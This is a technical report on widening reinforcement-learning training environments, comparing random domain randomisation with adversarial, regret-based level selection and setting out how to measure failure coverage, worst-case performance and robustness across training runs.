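# Random Changes versus Adversarial Selection of Environments in Reinforcement Learning Training

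## Two ways to widen training, and what each optimises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in later attempts. Most of these attempts take place in a simulator, which can run millions of them cheaply. But an agent that has mastered its simulator's usual conditions can still fail when a wall moves or the ground gets slippery.

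Developers can widen the set of training environments in two main ways. They can change environments at random, or they can search for environments on which the current agent does badly or has most to learn. Choosing between random and adversarial methods involves more than one decision. A developer has to decide what the finished agent should be good at and, separately, where new environments come from and which of them the agent trains on.

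### Agents, returns and levels

A policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. The return is the total reward over one attempt, usually discounted so that a reward arriving t steps later counts for γ^t of its value, with γ a little below 1. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) explains that a γ near zero produces a short-sighted agent. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

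Two examples will recur. The first is a maze from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge. The agent has to find a goal but sees only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and its own heading. If it arrives at step M of a permitted T, it earns 1 − 0.9·M/T, so it earns 0.55 for arriving halfway through the permitted steps and nothing if it never arrives. The second is a simulated two-legged walker from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), trained on ground with stumps, pits, stairs and rough patches. The walker receives reward throughout the attempt and loses 100 points if it falls.

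A level is one fully specified environment. In the maze, it is one arrangement of start, goal and walls. For the walker, it is one setting of the terrain, and of friction and mass if they are adjustable in the simulator.

Good results in training are a poor guide to how an agent will do on unfamiliar levels. Agents often fail in environments only slightly different from those they trained in, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. Sometimes the simulator could not have produced the new level, but agents also fail on levels well within its range. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, describe an agent that trained on mazes with randomly scattered obstacles and then could not find the goal in Four Rooms, a simple layout of four chambers joined by doorways. Random placement can produce Four Rooms but almost never does, so the agent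 had rarely met a long wall and had not learned to walk around one.

A training run can visit only a tiny fraction of the possible levels. The maze has 169 free tiles, and placing a start, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks on them gives more than 10^47 layouts. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained their maze agents for about 350 million steps. What an agent learns therefore depends on which structures appear often enough for it to learn from them.

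Adding harder levels is not enough by itself. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that when the terrain is mostly too difficult, a walker may learn to stay upright and avoid the 100-point penalty without ever trying to walk forward.

### The level space

To compare remedies one needs a precise account of what can vary. The standard model of a task with incomplete observations, the partially observable Markov decision process, lists the possible actions, observations and states, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, a reward rule and the discount. Dennis and colleagues add one item, a set Θ of free parameters that influence how the state changes, and call the result an underspecified process:

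$$\mathcal{M} = \langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$$

Fixing a value θ from Θ turns this template into a level. In the maze, θ lists the tiles that hold the start, the goal and the walls, and for the walker it is eight terrain numbers. The definition also lets the parameters change at every time step, so θ could be a sequence of pushes on a robot's joints. The level space is the set of all levels the template can produce. V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ.

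The reference distribution D, defined over the level space, describes the levels that the agent will have to handle. The agent's ordinary performance is its mean performance on new levels drawn from D. Training levels need not be drawn from D. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as a separate class of problem, in which the learner may change the training distribution during training, provided that it draws only from the permitted training set.

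That condition limits both methods. If the walker's simulator has no parameter for ice, neither random changes nor adversarial selection can put the walker on ice. Jiang and colleagues say their own methods cannot be expected to produce robust agents when the free parameters fit the target domain badly, and they call choosing those parameters a hard problem in its own right.

### Three objectives

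With the level space in hand, "do well on many levels" can mean at least three things. A developer can ask for the highest expected return over a fixed distribution, the highest return on the worst level, or the smallest maximum regret:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\,[V(\pi,\theta)]$$

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ V(\pi,\theta)$$

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\Big]$$

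The bracketed term in the last line is the regret, which is the best return any policy could achieve on the level minus the return this policy achieves on it.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose there are only three levels, A, B and C, which make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the reference distribution, and a developer must choose among three policies.

| Policy | Return on A | Return on B | Return on C | Expected return | Worst return | Maximum regret |
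|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | **0.90** | 0 | 0.8 |
| P2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 | **0.2** |
| P3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | **0.1** | 0.9 |

P1 has the highest expected return because it is perfect on the common level and the other two levels add little to the average. P3 has the best worst case because it is the only policy that never scores zero, though it is poor everywhere. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best available return on a level, which is 1.0 on A, 0.8 on B and 0.1 on C. P1 falls 0.8 short on B and P3 falls 0.9 short on A. P2 is never more than 0.2 short, so it is the best policy under minimax regret.

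Choosing P2 over P1 lowers ordinary performance by 0.108 and adds competence on B. It does not improve performance on C, where P2 scores zero. P2's regret on C is only 0.1, because no available policy does much better. If a zero on C means a wrecked robot, the developer would want that outcome to have a large negative return.

The first objective depends heavily on D, so training on randomly drawn levels can favour either P1 or P2. If C stays at 1% and B becomes more common at A's expense, P2 also has the higher expected return once B's share passes 19.8%. With equal shares, P2 averages 0.53 and P1 averages 0.33.

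When the shares themselves are uncertain, the developer can take a middle course and maximise expected return under the least favourable distribution within a stated set. This distributionally robust approach, described by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, tends to produce less conservative policies than training for the pure worst case. If B's share could be anything from 9% to 30%, with C still at 1%, P1 guarantees a mean of at least 0.69 and P2 a mean of at least 0.792, so P2 is the better choice even without considering regret.

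The worst-case objective has a different weakness. If P3's return on C were also zero, no policy could score there. All three would then have a worst return of zero, so the objective could not distinguish them, although their maximum regrets would not change. An adversary trained only to lower the agent's return is rewarded for producing levels like that. Jaques and Dennis show one such adversary completely walling off the goal in the maze, which leaves the agent nothing to learn.

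Dennis and colleagues link the three objectives to older rules for decisions under ignorance: Laplace's principle of insufficient reason (which treats all possibilities as equally likely), Wald's maximin and Savage's minimax regret. They also prove that, under certain conditions, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that every return is clearly a success or a failure, with the gap between the two classes wider than the spread within either.

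The other two rules can miss it. In one of their examples, a steady policy earns 75 on each of five levels, while five riskier policies each earn 100 on four levels and nothing on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. With equal weights, the risky policies win with an average of 80. The steady policy wins on regret because its maximum regret is 25, compared with 100 for each risky policy. Reweighting the levels does not help, since at least one risky policy averages 80 or more however the levels are weighted.

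The invented case meets the theorem's conditions if scores of 0.8 and above count as success and scores of 0.1 and below count as failure, because P2 succeeds wherever any of the three policies does. But the conditions are demanding. If we add a specialist, P4, that scores 1.0 on C and zero elsewhere, P1 and P2 have a regret of 1.0 on C, P4 has a regret of 1.0 on A, and P3 has the smallest maximum regret, 0.9. Adding a policy that nobody would choose therefore changes the choice from P2 to P3, the weakest policy in the table. Minimax regret is attractive when one policy can handle nearly every solvable level, but it can be as conservative as the worst-case rule when levels require incompatible skills.

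### From objectives to training

The usual way to turn an objective into a training procedure is a game between a student, the agent, and a teacher that proposes levels to maximise a score. Unsupervised environment design is the family of methods in which an automatic teacher adapts its levels to the agent. If the score is the agent's regret, the teacher selects levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the score is the negative of the agent's return, the teacher selects levels where that return is lowest. If the score is a constant, all levels score equally and the teacher can draw them at random. This last case is domain randomisation, which trains on levels from a fixed distribution regardless of the agent's current weaknesses.

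*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still states the framing in the same terms, but adopts another score, learnability, equal to p(1−p) for an agent that succeeds on a level with probability p. The score peaks at p = 0.5 and is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. Learnability corresponds to none of the three objectives above, because it ranks levels by how useful they are for practice now and sets no standard for the finished policy.

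Choosing levels by their score does not ensure that training meets its objective. A regret-maximising teacher yields a minimax-regret student if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, but Jiang and colleagues stress that their theory does not guarantee that training gets there. The teacher also usually cannot compute true regret, because that requires the best possible policy for each level, so it relies on estimates. Samvelyan warns that these estimates can lead the teacher to choose levels where the agent did badly by chance and overlook levels that would have taught it something.

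### Where levels come from, and which ones the agent trains on

So far "teacher" has covered two jobs, which Jiang and colleagues separate. A generator produces candidate levels, and a curator selects which existing levels the agent will see again. Candidates can be fresh random draws, outputs of a learned generator, or small random edits to existing levels, such as moving one wall. Training can then treat all candidates alike or select among them by a score.

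Most of the combinations have names. PLR replays the highest-scoring of many randomly drawn levels, PAIRED trains a generator to maximise regret, REPAIRED adds replay to PAIRED, and ACCEL edits high-scoring levels.

| Source of candidates | Train on all alike | Select by score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draws | Domain randomisation | PLR |
| Random edits | Random walk through the level space | ACCEL |
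| Learned generator | PAIRED | REPAIRED |

From here on, "adversary" means any procedure that chooses training levels by a score computed from the current agent's behaviour. PAIRED qualifies although it has no curator, because the score shapes its generator. Domain randomisation and the random walk are the only entries in the table without an adversary. The random walk is a slower form of domain randomisation, since after enough unselected edits the positions of the walls are random.

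The way candidate environments are generated matters even when the score stays the same. Dennis and colleagues had their learned generator build mazes either by choosing a location for each object in turn or by going through the grid tile by tile and choosing what to put there. The longest routes that agents learned to solve averaged about 15 steps with the first method and about 2 with the second. They guess that an untrained generator working tile by tile produces mostly impossible mazes, from which neither the agents nor the generator can start to learn.

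Fresh draws can fail in a similar way. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), most of the problems produced by drawing a level and a task independently are unsolvable. A selection rule can only choose among the levels that are drawn. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that methods which select among random draws fail in larger environments, and concludes that such environments need learned generators.

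Another option is to combine random edits with adversarial selection. For example, the algorithm can start with a maze on which the agent's estimated regret is high and add or remove a few blocks at random. It then runs the agent on the edited maze without training on it, estimates the regret again, and keeps the new maze for later training only if the estimate is high. The procedure is both random and adversarial because it edits mazes at random but selects them for high estimated regret.

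Parker-Holder and colleagues state that their method assumes regret varies smoothly, so the neighbours of a high-regret level tend to have high regret too. This assumption can fail in mazes, where one extra block in a narrow corridor may cut off the goal. True regret then drops to zero because no policy can succeed. The second scoring step is meant to discard such levels, but how well it does so depends on the accuracy of the regret estimate.

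The maze experiments of Parker-Holder and colleagues come close to varying one choice at a time. All agents had the same number of training updates, and their starting levels came from the same random generator. Over twelve test mazes, with five training runs per method, domain randomisation solved 62% of attempts on average. Selecting among the random draws by estimated regret raised this to 71%, and adding random edits to the selection raised it to 88%. Computation was not equal, because the selecting methods also used simulator time to score levels that they never trained on. Even so, changing the source of levels by adding edits brought the larger gain in these mazes.

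## Measuring failure coverage, ordinary performance and robustness

The maze scores of 62%, 71% and 88% are averages over twelve test mazes. Such an average can rise because the agent has overcome many kinds of failure or just one common kind, and it doesn't show how the agent does on its worst mazes. Comparing random with adversarial training therefore requires several measurements, which should be chosen before training starts because afterwards it is too easy to find a test set or a definition of failure that favours one method.

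### What counts as a failure

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, treat failure as a yes-or-no outcome of one episode, meaning one attempt at a level. For their simulated racing car, any collision with a wall was a failure. For their simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing, it was a failure if the head dropped below a fixed height. Chance can make the same level end well once and badly the next time, so each level θ has its own failure probability f(θ). The agent's failure probability under the reference distribution D is the average of these:

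$$p=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}[f(\theta)]$$

If an episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, ordinary performance is 1 − p.

The definition of success can change which agent looks better. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, count an episode on a four-legged robot as a success only if the robot never falls and ends a set distance from where it started. A robot that stands still, like the two-legged walker that learns to stay upright without trying to walk, would pass a test that counted only falls.

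A failure rate also depends on what disturbs the agent. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks in which a disturbance can affect the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise or chosen by an adversary, and it can occur at every step or once an episode. If D describes random gusts of wind, only the failure rate under random gusts estimates p, although the failure rate under gusts chosen by an adversary may be more useful for finding weaknesses.

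### Finding, including and repairing

A search finds a failure when it produces a level on which the agent fails. The training set includes that failure once it contains that level or similar ones. Training has repaired the failure only if the agent then succeeds on new levels of the same kind.

Rerunning an agent on the levels it failed earlier is a poor test of whether its failures have been fixed. Uesato and colleagues reran five humanoid agents from the starting poses that had caused falls during training. One of the five no longer fell from any of those poses but still fell from others, so a test using only the old poses would have missed its remaining failures.

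Training on levels outside the reference distribution can also repair failures. In the same work, training a racing car on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test distribution cut its failure probability on that distribution roughly 20-fold. Counting how many of the found failures went into the training set would have missed that gain. The three stages need separate counts, and repairs need to be counted on new levels.

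### Random testing and its limits

The simplest test draws levels from D, runs the agent and counts failures. If the agent fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

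10,000 tests without a failure support, at most, the claim that the agent's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

That may be far too weak. The median humanoid agent of Uesato and colleagues fell once in about 110,000 episodes. It would pass 10,000 random tests without a fall 91% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, and training the agent had taken fewer than 300,000. (Their appendix states that 2/p tests would miss every failure more than half the time, but the formula gives e⁻², or about 13.5%.)

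It is also hard to choose between reliable agents using random tests. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, 36 had not failed once by the end of the random tests, so there was no basis for choosing among those 36.

The 3/n bound applies to the total failure probability, so passing every test is little evidence that an agent can handle any particular rare situation. If black ice appears in one level in 100,000, 10,000 random tests will probably include no ice, and an agent that always falls on ice will usually pass them all.

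### Guided searches for failures

A guided search uses information already gathered about the agent to choose the next test. It can be designed to find any failure, the most likely failure, or a varied collection of failures.

Uesato and colleagues wanted to find a failure in as few episodes as possible. A reliable agent fails too rarely for its failures to guide the search, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure on a given level. The search then drew 1,000 tracks for the car, or 10,000 poses for the humanoid, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

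| Median over five agents | Random testing | Guided search | Median reduction in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car: episodes to first failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid: episodes to first failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The saving in time was smaller because the network needed training. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, but training the network took another 70 minutes, so the total time fell by a factor of 61. The method also relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions, so it does not help with a weakness that first appears late in training.

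These figures are for finding one failure, and a search that does this quickly can have poor coverage of other kinds. Uesato and colleagues point out that, if the failure probabilities were known, the fastest search would repeatedly run the agent on the level where it is most likely to fail. Such a search would never find a second kind of failure.

They use the same network for a different task, estimating p. Here the search favours levels with a high predicted failure probability but corrects for doing so. If it tests icy levels ten times as often as D would supply them, each failure on ice counts one tenth. In general each failure gets the weight

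$$w(\theta)=\frac{D(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

where q is the distribution that the search actually draws from. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some chance to every level that D contains and the agent can fail on. To come within a factor of three of the true p with 95% confidence, the weighted search needed 750 episodes for the car, against 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid it needed 15,000 against 510,000.

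Uesato and colleagues take these results as a sign that the search covers all possible failures, because neglecting some of them would make the weighted estimate erratic. This argument is convincing for failures that contribute a large part of p. But the search could entirely miss a kind of failure that accounts for 1% of p, and the estimate would shift by only 1%, which is too little to notice when the tolerance is a factor of three.

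Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a determined search can nearly always produce a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into any driver's lane at the last moment. Engineers therefore need to know which failures to expect.

The method turns the search into a reinforcement learning problem. A second learner chooses new disturbances, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, at every time step. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator applies the disturbances, lets the system under test respond, and returns the likelihood of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred. The learner does not need access to the simulator's internals.

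The reward depends on whether a run reaches a failure and how likely the run is. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a run that reaches a failure receives a constant, usually zero, while a run that ends without one receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the system was from failing. The learner can therefore work on reducing the penalty before it has found any failure. The reward also adds the logarithm of the likelihood at each step. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that end in failure, the most probable one receives the highest total.

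Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of an impending collision, by searching simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions. They also ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the system it was to replace, and searched for likely encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Such a comparison is also useful in training, because a level cannot be impossible if the older system avoids failure in it. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences by sampling, but *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures and did so more efficiently.

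A search for the single most likely failure can still return many versions of one accident. *Quality-diversity* search deals with this by keeping a grid in which each cell represents one combination of features and stores the level with those features on which the agent has done worst. The search picks a stored level, makes a small random change, and tests the agent on the result. It stores the new level in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the agent does worse on the new level than on the one already there. Because the search compares levels only within a cell, a severe failure in one cell cannot displace a moderate failure in another.

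*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applied a search called MADRID to TiZero, a football-playing system that had trained for 45 days. Each level was a starting position for the ball and twenty players. MADRID sorted levels into a grid with 160 cells for the ball's position, repeated for each of 51 reference policies (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots). Regret was the goal difference that a reference policy achieved against TiZero, minus the goal difference that TiZero achieved against itself from the same position, averaged over four repetitions.

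The comparison included two simpler searches. One drew random positions and kept no grid. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was better than the reference policies on ordinary random positions. The other kept the grid but filled it only with fresh random positions. It matched MADRID early and then fell behind, which suggests that small changes to known failures become more valuable once the easy failures are in the grid. On the levels MADRID found, the reference policies scored against TiZero within 128 steps (a full game has 3,000) about 70% of the time.

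The researchers then watched the worst levels and described the mistakes. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, shot from narrow angles, and could not stop an opponent who moved slowly. The researchers left further training on these levels to future work, so the study measures how well a search finds failures but does not test whether training can correct them.

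### Counting kinds of failure

Failure coverage is the share of distinct kinds of failure that a search has found or a training set contains. Measuring it requires a rule for when two failures are of the same kind. Researchers usually sort failures into a grid, treat those in the same cell as the same kind, and count the cells that contain at least one failure.

Suppose a developer tests a walking robot on levels that differ in friction and slope, and divides the levels into a grid of 20 cells, with five bands of friction and four of slope. With the same number of episodes, random search finds a total of 40 failures across 12 cells, and an adversary finds 900 across 3 cells. Failure coverage is therefore 60% for random search and 15% for the adversary, although the adversary finds more than twenty times as many failures.

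If the developer also records the height of the steps in each level, in ten bands, each old cell splits into ten, making 200 cells. The adversary's 900 failures could cover all 30 of the new cells inside its three old ones. Random search has only 40 failures, and some of them will share a cell, so it might cover 25, which would now put the adversary ahead.

A third developer may sort the same failures by cause. Perhaps all 40 random failures are slips on low-friction ground, while the adversary's three cells contain a slip, a trip over a step and a foot caught between blocks.

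| How the developer divides failures | Random search | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and slope (20 cells) | **12** | 3 |
| Friction, slope and step height (200 cells) | 25 | **30** |
| Cause of the fall (3 causes) | 1 | **3** |

Each of these counts suits a different purpose. Counting failures by friction and slope is right if the developer wants to know where the robot can safely go, while counting by cause is better if each cause needs its own repair. The two counts could also differ in the football study. MADRID found high-regret levels all over the pitch, but it grouped them by ball position rather than by type of mistake, so one misunderstanding of the offside rule could fill many cells.

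The developer therefore has to choose the cells before seeing the failures, and should ideally report the count for at least two grids. Adding more features doesn't solve the problem, because eight terrain parameters with five bands each already make 390,625 cells, nearly all of which would stay empty. MADRID's grid used only the ball's two coordinates, out of 42 numbers that describe a level.

A second weakness of the percentages is that they count all 20 cells, though some may contain no possible failure, or only levels that no robot could pass. If failures can occur in only 15 cells, random search has covered 80% of those. A practical substitute for the denominator is the number of cells in which at least one search found a failure. If one of the adversary's three cells is among random search's 12, the combined set has 14 cells, of which random search covers 86% and the adversary 21%.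 These percentages depend on which searches took part, so they cannot be compared across studies.

Independent random draws also allow an estimate of what the search has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, from statistics, is that the chance of the next failure falling in a new cell is roughly the number of cells with exactly one failure divided by the total number of failures. If 4 of the 12 cells contain one failure each, that chance is 4/40, or 10%. The formula does not apply to failures the adversary finds, because they are not independent draws from D. The formula also weights cells by how often D produces failures in them, so all eight empty cells could still contain rare but serious failures.

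Finally, a cell with more tests has more chances to show a failure. A developer can reduce this effect by rerunning each failing level and counting the cell only if the agent fails in, say, at least half of the new episodes. Reruns are especially important for quality-diversity search, because a cell that keeps the highest of many noisy regret estimates tends to keep an overestimate.

### Scoring the worst levels fairly

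Ordinary performance is easier to measure. With one episode on each of 10,000 new levels from D, the standard error of a success rate is at most half a percentage point. Running ten episodes on each of 1,000 levels takes the same number of episodes but is usually less precise, because levels differ and the sample contains fewer of them.

Performance on bad levels does need repeated episodes, because the tester first has to identify which levels are bad. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object to the common practice of testing on a few hand-designed levels. The choice of levels is arbitrary, they argue, and it does not test whether an agent can cope with its worst solvable cases. They propose measuring CVaR, or conditional value at risk, which here means the mean success rate on the worst given percentage of levels. Their protocol has four steps:

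1. Draw 10,000 random levels, keeping only those where the agent can reach the goal.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on the selected levels and report the mean success rate of the new episodes.

At α = 100%, this measure is ordinary performance on solvable levels. In one of the navigation tasks, the training methods performed about equally at α = 100% but clearly differed on the worst levels, so an average alone would have hidden the difference.

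The fourth step is easy to skip and expensive to omit. Imagine an agent that succeeds half the time on every level, so that its worst levels are no worse than any others. A tester runs four episodes on each level. By chance, the agent will fail all four on 1/16 of the levels (6.25%) and succeed exactly once on 4/16 (25%). The apparent worst quarter consists of all the levels with no success, plus enough levels with one success to make up the remaining 18.75%. Scoring them on the same four episodes gives

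$$\frac{0.0625\times 0+0.1875\times 0.25}{0.25}=0.1875$$

The agent seems to succeed 19% of the time on its worst quarter of levels, but the true figure is 50%. Gilewicz and colleagues also got 19% in a simulation with 2,000 levels. To avoid this error, they run two separate sets of episodes, rank the levels on one set and score them on the other, then swap the sets and average the results. This gave 49% in the simulation.

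More episodes per level reduce the bias slowly. With ten, the same agent would appear to score 0.30 on its worst quarter and 0.09 on its worst 1%.

The bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent always succeeds on 80% of levels and always fails on the other 20%. Its worst quarter contains all the levels it fails and a few it always solves, so its true score is 0.20. Its results don't vary between episodes, so its score on the original episodes is also 0.20. It therefore scores slightly higher than the agent above without a rerun (0.20 to 0.19), but much lower with one (0.20 to 0.50).

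Rerunning the selected levels on fresh episodes gives a score with a milder bias in the opposite direction. The ranking is still noisy, so the selected levels include some where the agent was merely unlucky and leave out some where it really does worse. The rerun score is therefore a little too high on average, and the score without a rerun is too low. Reporting both scores gives a rough range for the true value.

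Restricting the measure to solvable levels is easy in a maze, where a program can check for a path to the goal, but rough terrain has no such check. Gilewicz and colleagues call a terrain solvable if any of the agents they trained succeeded on it at least once in one set of episodes, and they use the other set for scoring. A terrain that only a better agent could cross therefore counts as unsolvable, so the measure can only compare agents on the same robot within the same study.

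### Held-out kinds of level

New levels from D test whether an agent has learned the situations that D produces often, while a held-out suite tests it on kinds of level that no method saw in training. Gilewicz and colleagues use seven families of terrain: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each family has four strengths, with 64 levels per strength, for a total of 1,792 levels. They also test on flat ground to check that training on rough terrain has not made ordinary walking worse. On three of their five robots, the training method that did best on random levels was not the best on the held-out families.

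However, a robot may score low on such a suite either because it has trouble with the regular layout of the trenches or because some of them are too wide for it to cross. The training terrain had gaps up to 6 cm wide, while the trenches in the suite are 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm wide (before scaling to the size of the robot). It helps to measure separately how large a feature the robot can handle, by increasing one feature at a time, keeping the others flat, and recording the largest value that the robot still passes half the time.

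Once a developer adjusts the training method using results on a held-out suite, the suite is no longer held out. A final comparison needs environment families that were not used to make those adjustments.

### Comparing two methods level by level

Two methods can have the same average success rate but solve different levels. If, out of 100 levels, one method solves levels 1 to 70 and the other solves levels 31 to 100, both score 70%, but there are 60 levels that only one of them solves. Rutherford and colleagues show these differences with a grid in which each square counts the levels that method A solves x% of the time and method B solves y% of the time. Both methods solve the levels on the diagonal equally often.

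Some of the distance from the diagonal is noise. Gilewicz and colleagues evaluate each method on 40 episodes per level, eight from each of five trained agents. They compare the average gap between the two methods' success rates with the gap that chance alone would produce between identical policies. On a level that both methods solve half the time, chance would produce an average gap of about 9 percentage points with 40 episodes each.

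This reference can be too small, because 40 episodes from five agents are not 40 independent results. Suppose each trained agent is equally likely to always solve a level or never solve it. All eight of an agent's episodes then have the same outcome, so each method effectively has five results. Two groups of five agents trained by the same method would differ by about 25 points on average. A gap above the reference shows that the two groups of agents differ on those levels, but not that the training methods caused the difference.

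### Reporting across training runs

The sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of training runs. Runs of the same method differ in their random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, and can produce agents of very different quality. Testing one agent on a million levels shows a lot about that agent but little about what another run would produce. Rutherford and colleagues and Gilewicz and colleagues therefore compute each score separately for each run, with five or ten runs per method.

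Rutherford and colleagues use error bars to show the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the mean, while Gilewicz and colleagues use them to show the standard deviation, which describes the spread between runs. With five runs, the standard error is 45% of the standard deviation, so identical results would look more than twice as consistent if reported with the standard error. Publishing the score of every run removes the ambiguity.

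Significance tests on so few runs can also mislead. On one robot, the best method in the comparison by Gilewicz and colleagues succeeded on 91.2% of levels. A method with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 was significantly worse. Another, with a mean of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4, was not significantly worse, because its runs varied too much to rule out chance. Yet the method with the 70.3% mean is the riskier choice for a developer who can do only one run.

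The developer also needs a rule for choosing which saved version of the agent to test. Uesato and colleagues found that their humanoid agent's reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest. Choosing the version with the fewest failures is reasonable, but its failure rate then needs to be measured on a fresh set of levels, for the same reason that the worst levels need to be retested with fresh episodes.

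## Randomising environments: parameters, ranges and schedules

Domain randomisation is the simpler of the two remedies, since it needs only a simulator with adjustable settings and a rule for sampling them. Choosing the rule is the hard part, and an agent trained with badly chosen ranges can perform worse than one trained on a single level.

### The procedure

A developer who randomises a simulator has six things to do, in this order:

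1. Choose which parameters may vary, such as friction, colours or the positions of walls.
2. Set a range for each parameter and decide how to spread the draws within it.
3. Check that success is still possible near the edges of the ranges, and that the reward still measures the task there.
4. Draw a new level at the start of each episode, or every few episodes.
5. Run the agent on that level and train it on the result.
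6. Widen the ranges as the agent improves.

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common version of domain randomisation, which draws every parameter independently and uniformly from a fixed range.

*GzDRL* (2026) includes a small example in which a simulated drone balances a pendulum. Every ten episodes, the simulator multiplied the mass, the inertia and the motors' response times by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The randomised agent received less reward during training than an agent with fixed settings (398 against 428), but more over 1,000 test episodes with randomised settings (643 against 440). The test settings resembled those the randomised agent had trained on, so the result shows the benefit of randomisation when the ranges suit the test conditions, but not how either agent would cope with a drone 30% heavier than the model.

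Training without first checking that the environments are solvable can waste a good part of the episodes. Mehta and colleagues first let the engine strength of a simulated moon lander vary from 6 to 20. Below about 8 the task is almost impossible, because the craft hits the ground too fast whatever the agent does. Uniform sampling would have spent a seventh of all episodes there. One way to find such settings in advance is to train a separate agent on each suspect combination of extreme values and closely examine those where even this specialist fails.

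The reward function also has to work across the full range of each randomised parameter. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward for lifting a block above 80 cm, and the developer randomises the table's height. On an 85 cm table, the arm earns the reward without touching the block. Measuring the lift from the table top solves the problem.

### Physical parameters

The physical parameters usually randomised are masses, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise. The agent has to act differently when these change but usually cannot observe them directly, so it helps to give the policy a memory of recent observations and actions. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained such a policy to push a box with an unknown centre of mass. On the real robot, the policy touched the box lightly with the gripper, then moved the gripper to a better place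 to push.

Drawing every parameter independently can produce physically impossible levels. For example, static friction, which resists the start of sliding, cannot be lower than dynamic friction, which resists sliding already under way. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a standard simulator routine that draws the two separately and lowers the dynamic value whenever it exceeds the static one. If both have the same range, half of all levels end up with equal values. The paper's fix is to draw dynamic friction first, then static friction between that value and its upper limit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns more generally that implausible combinations can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter.

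A simulator may have no parameter for some physical effects, such as friction inside a motor's gears. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that changing a simulator's physical parameters is equivalent to adding extra torque at the robot's joints, but that the available parameters can produce only certain patterns of torque. They therefore add random torques directly. At the start of each episode they draw random weights for a small neural network, which then computes an extra torque for each joint from the robot's current state. A policy trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions than policies from existing methods, both in simulation and on a full-sized humanoid. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, label a similar use of random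 networks "adversarial", but this report counts it as domain randomisation because the networks do not respond to the agent's weaknesses.

### Appearance

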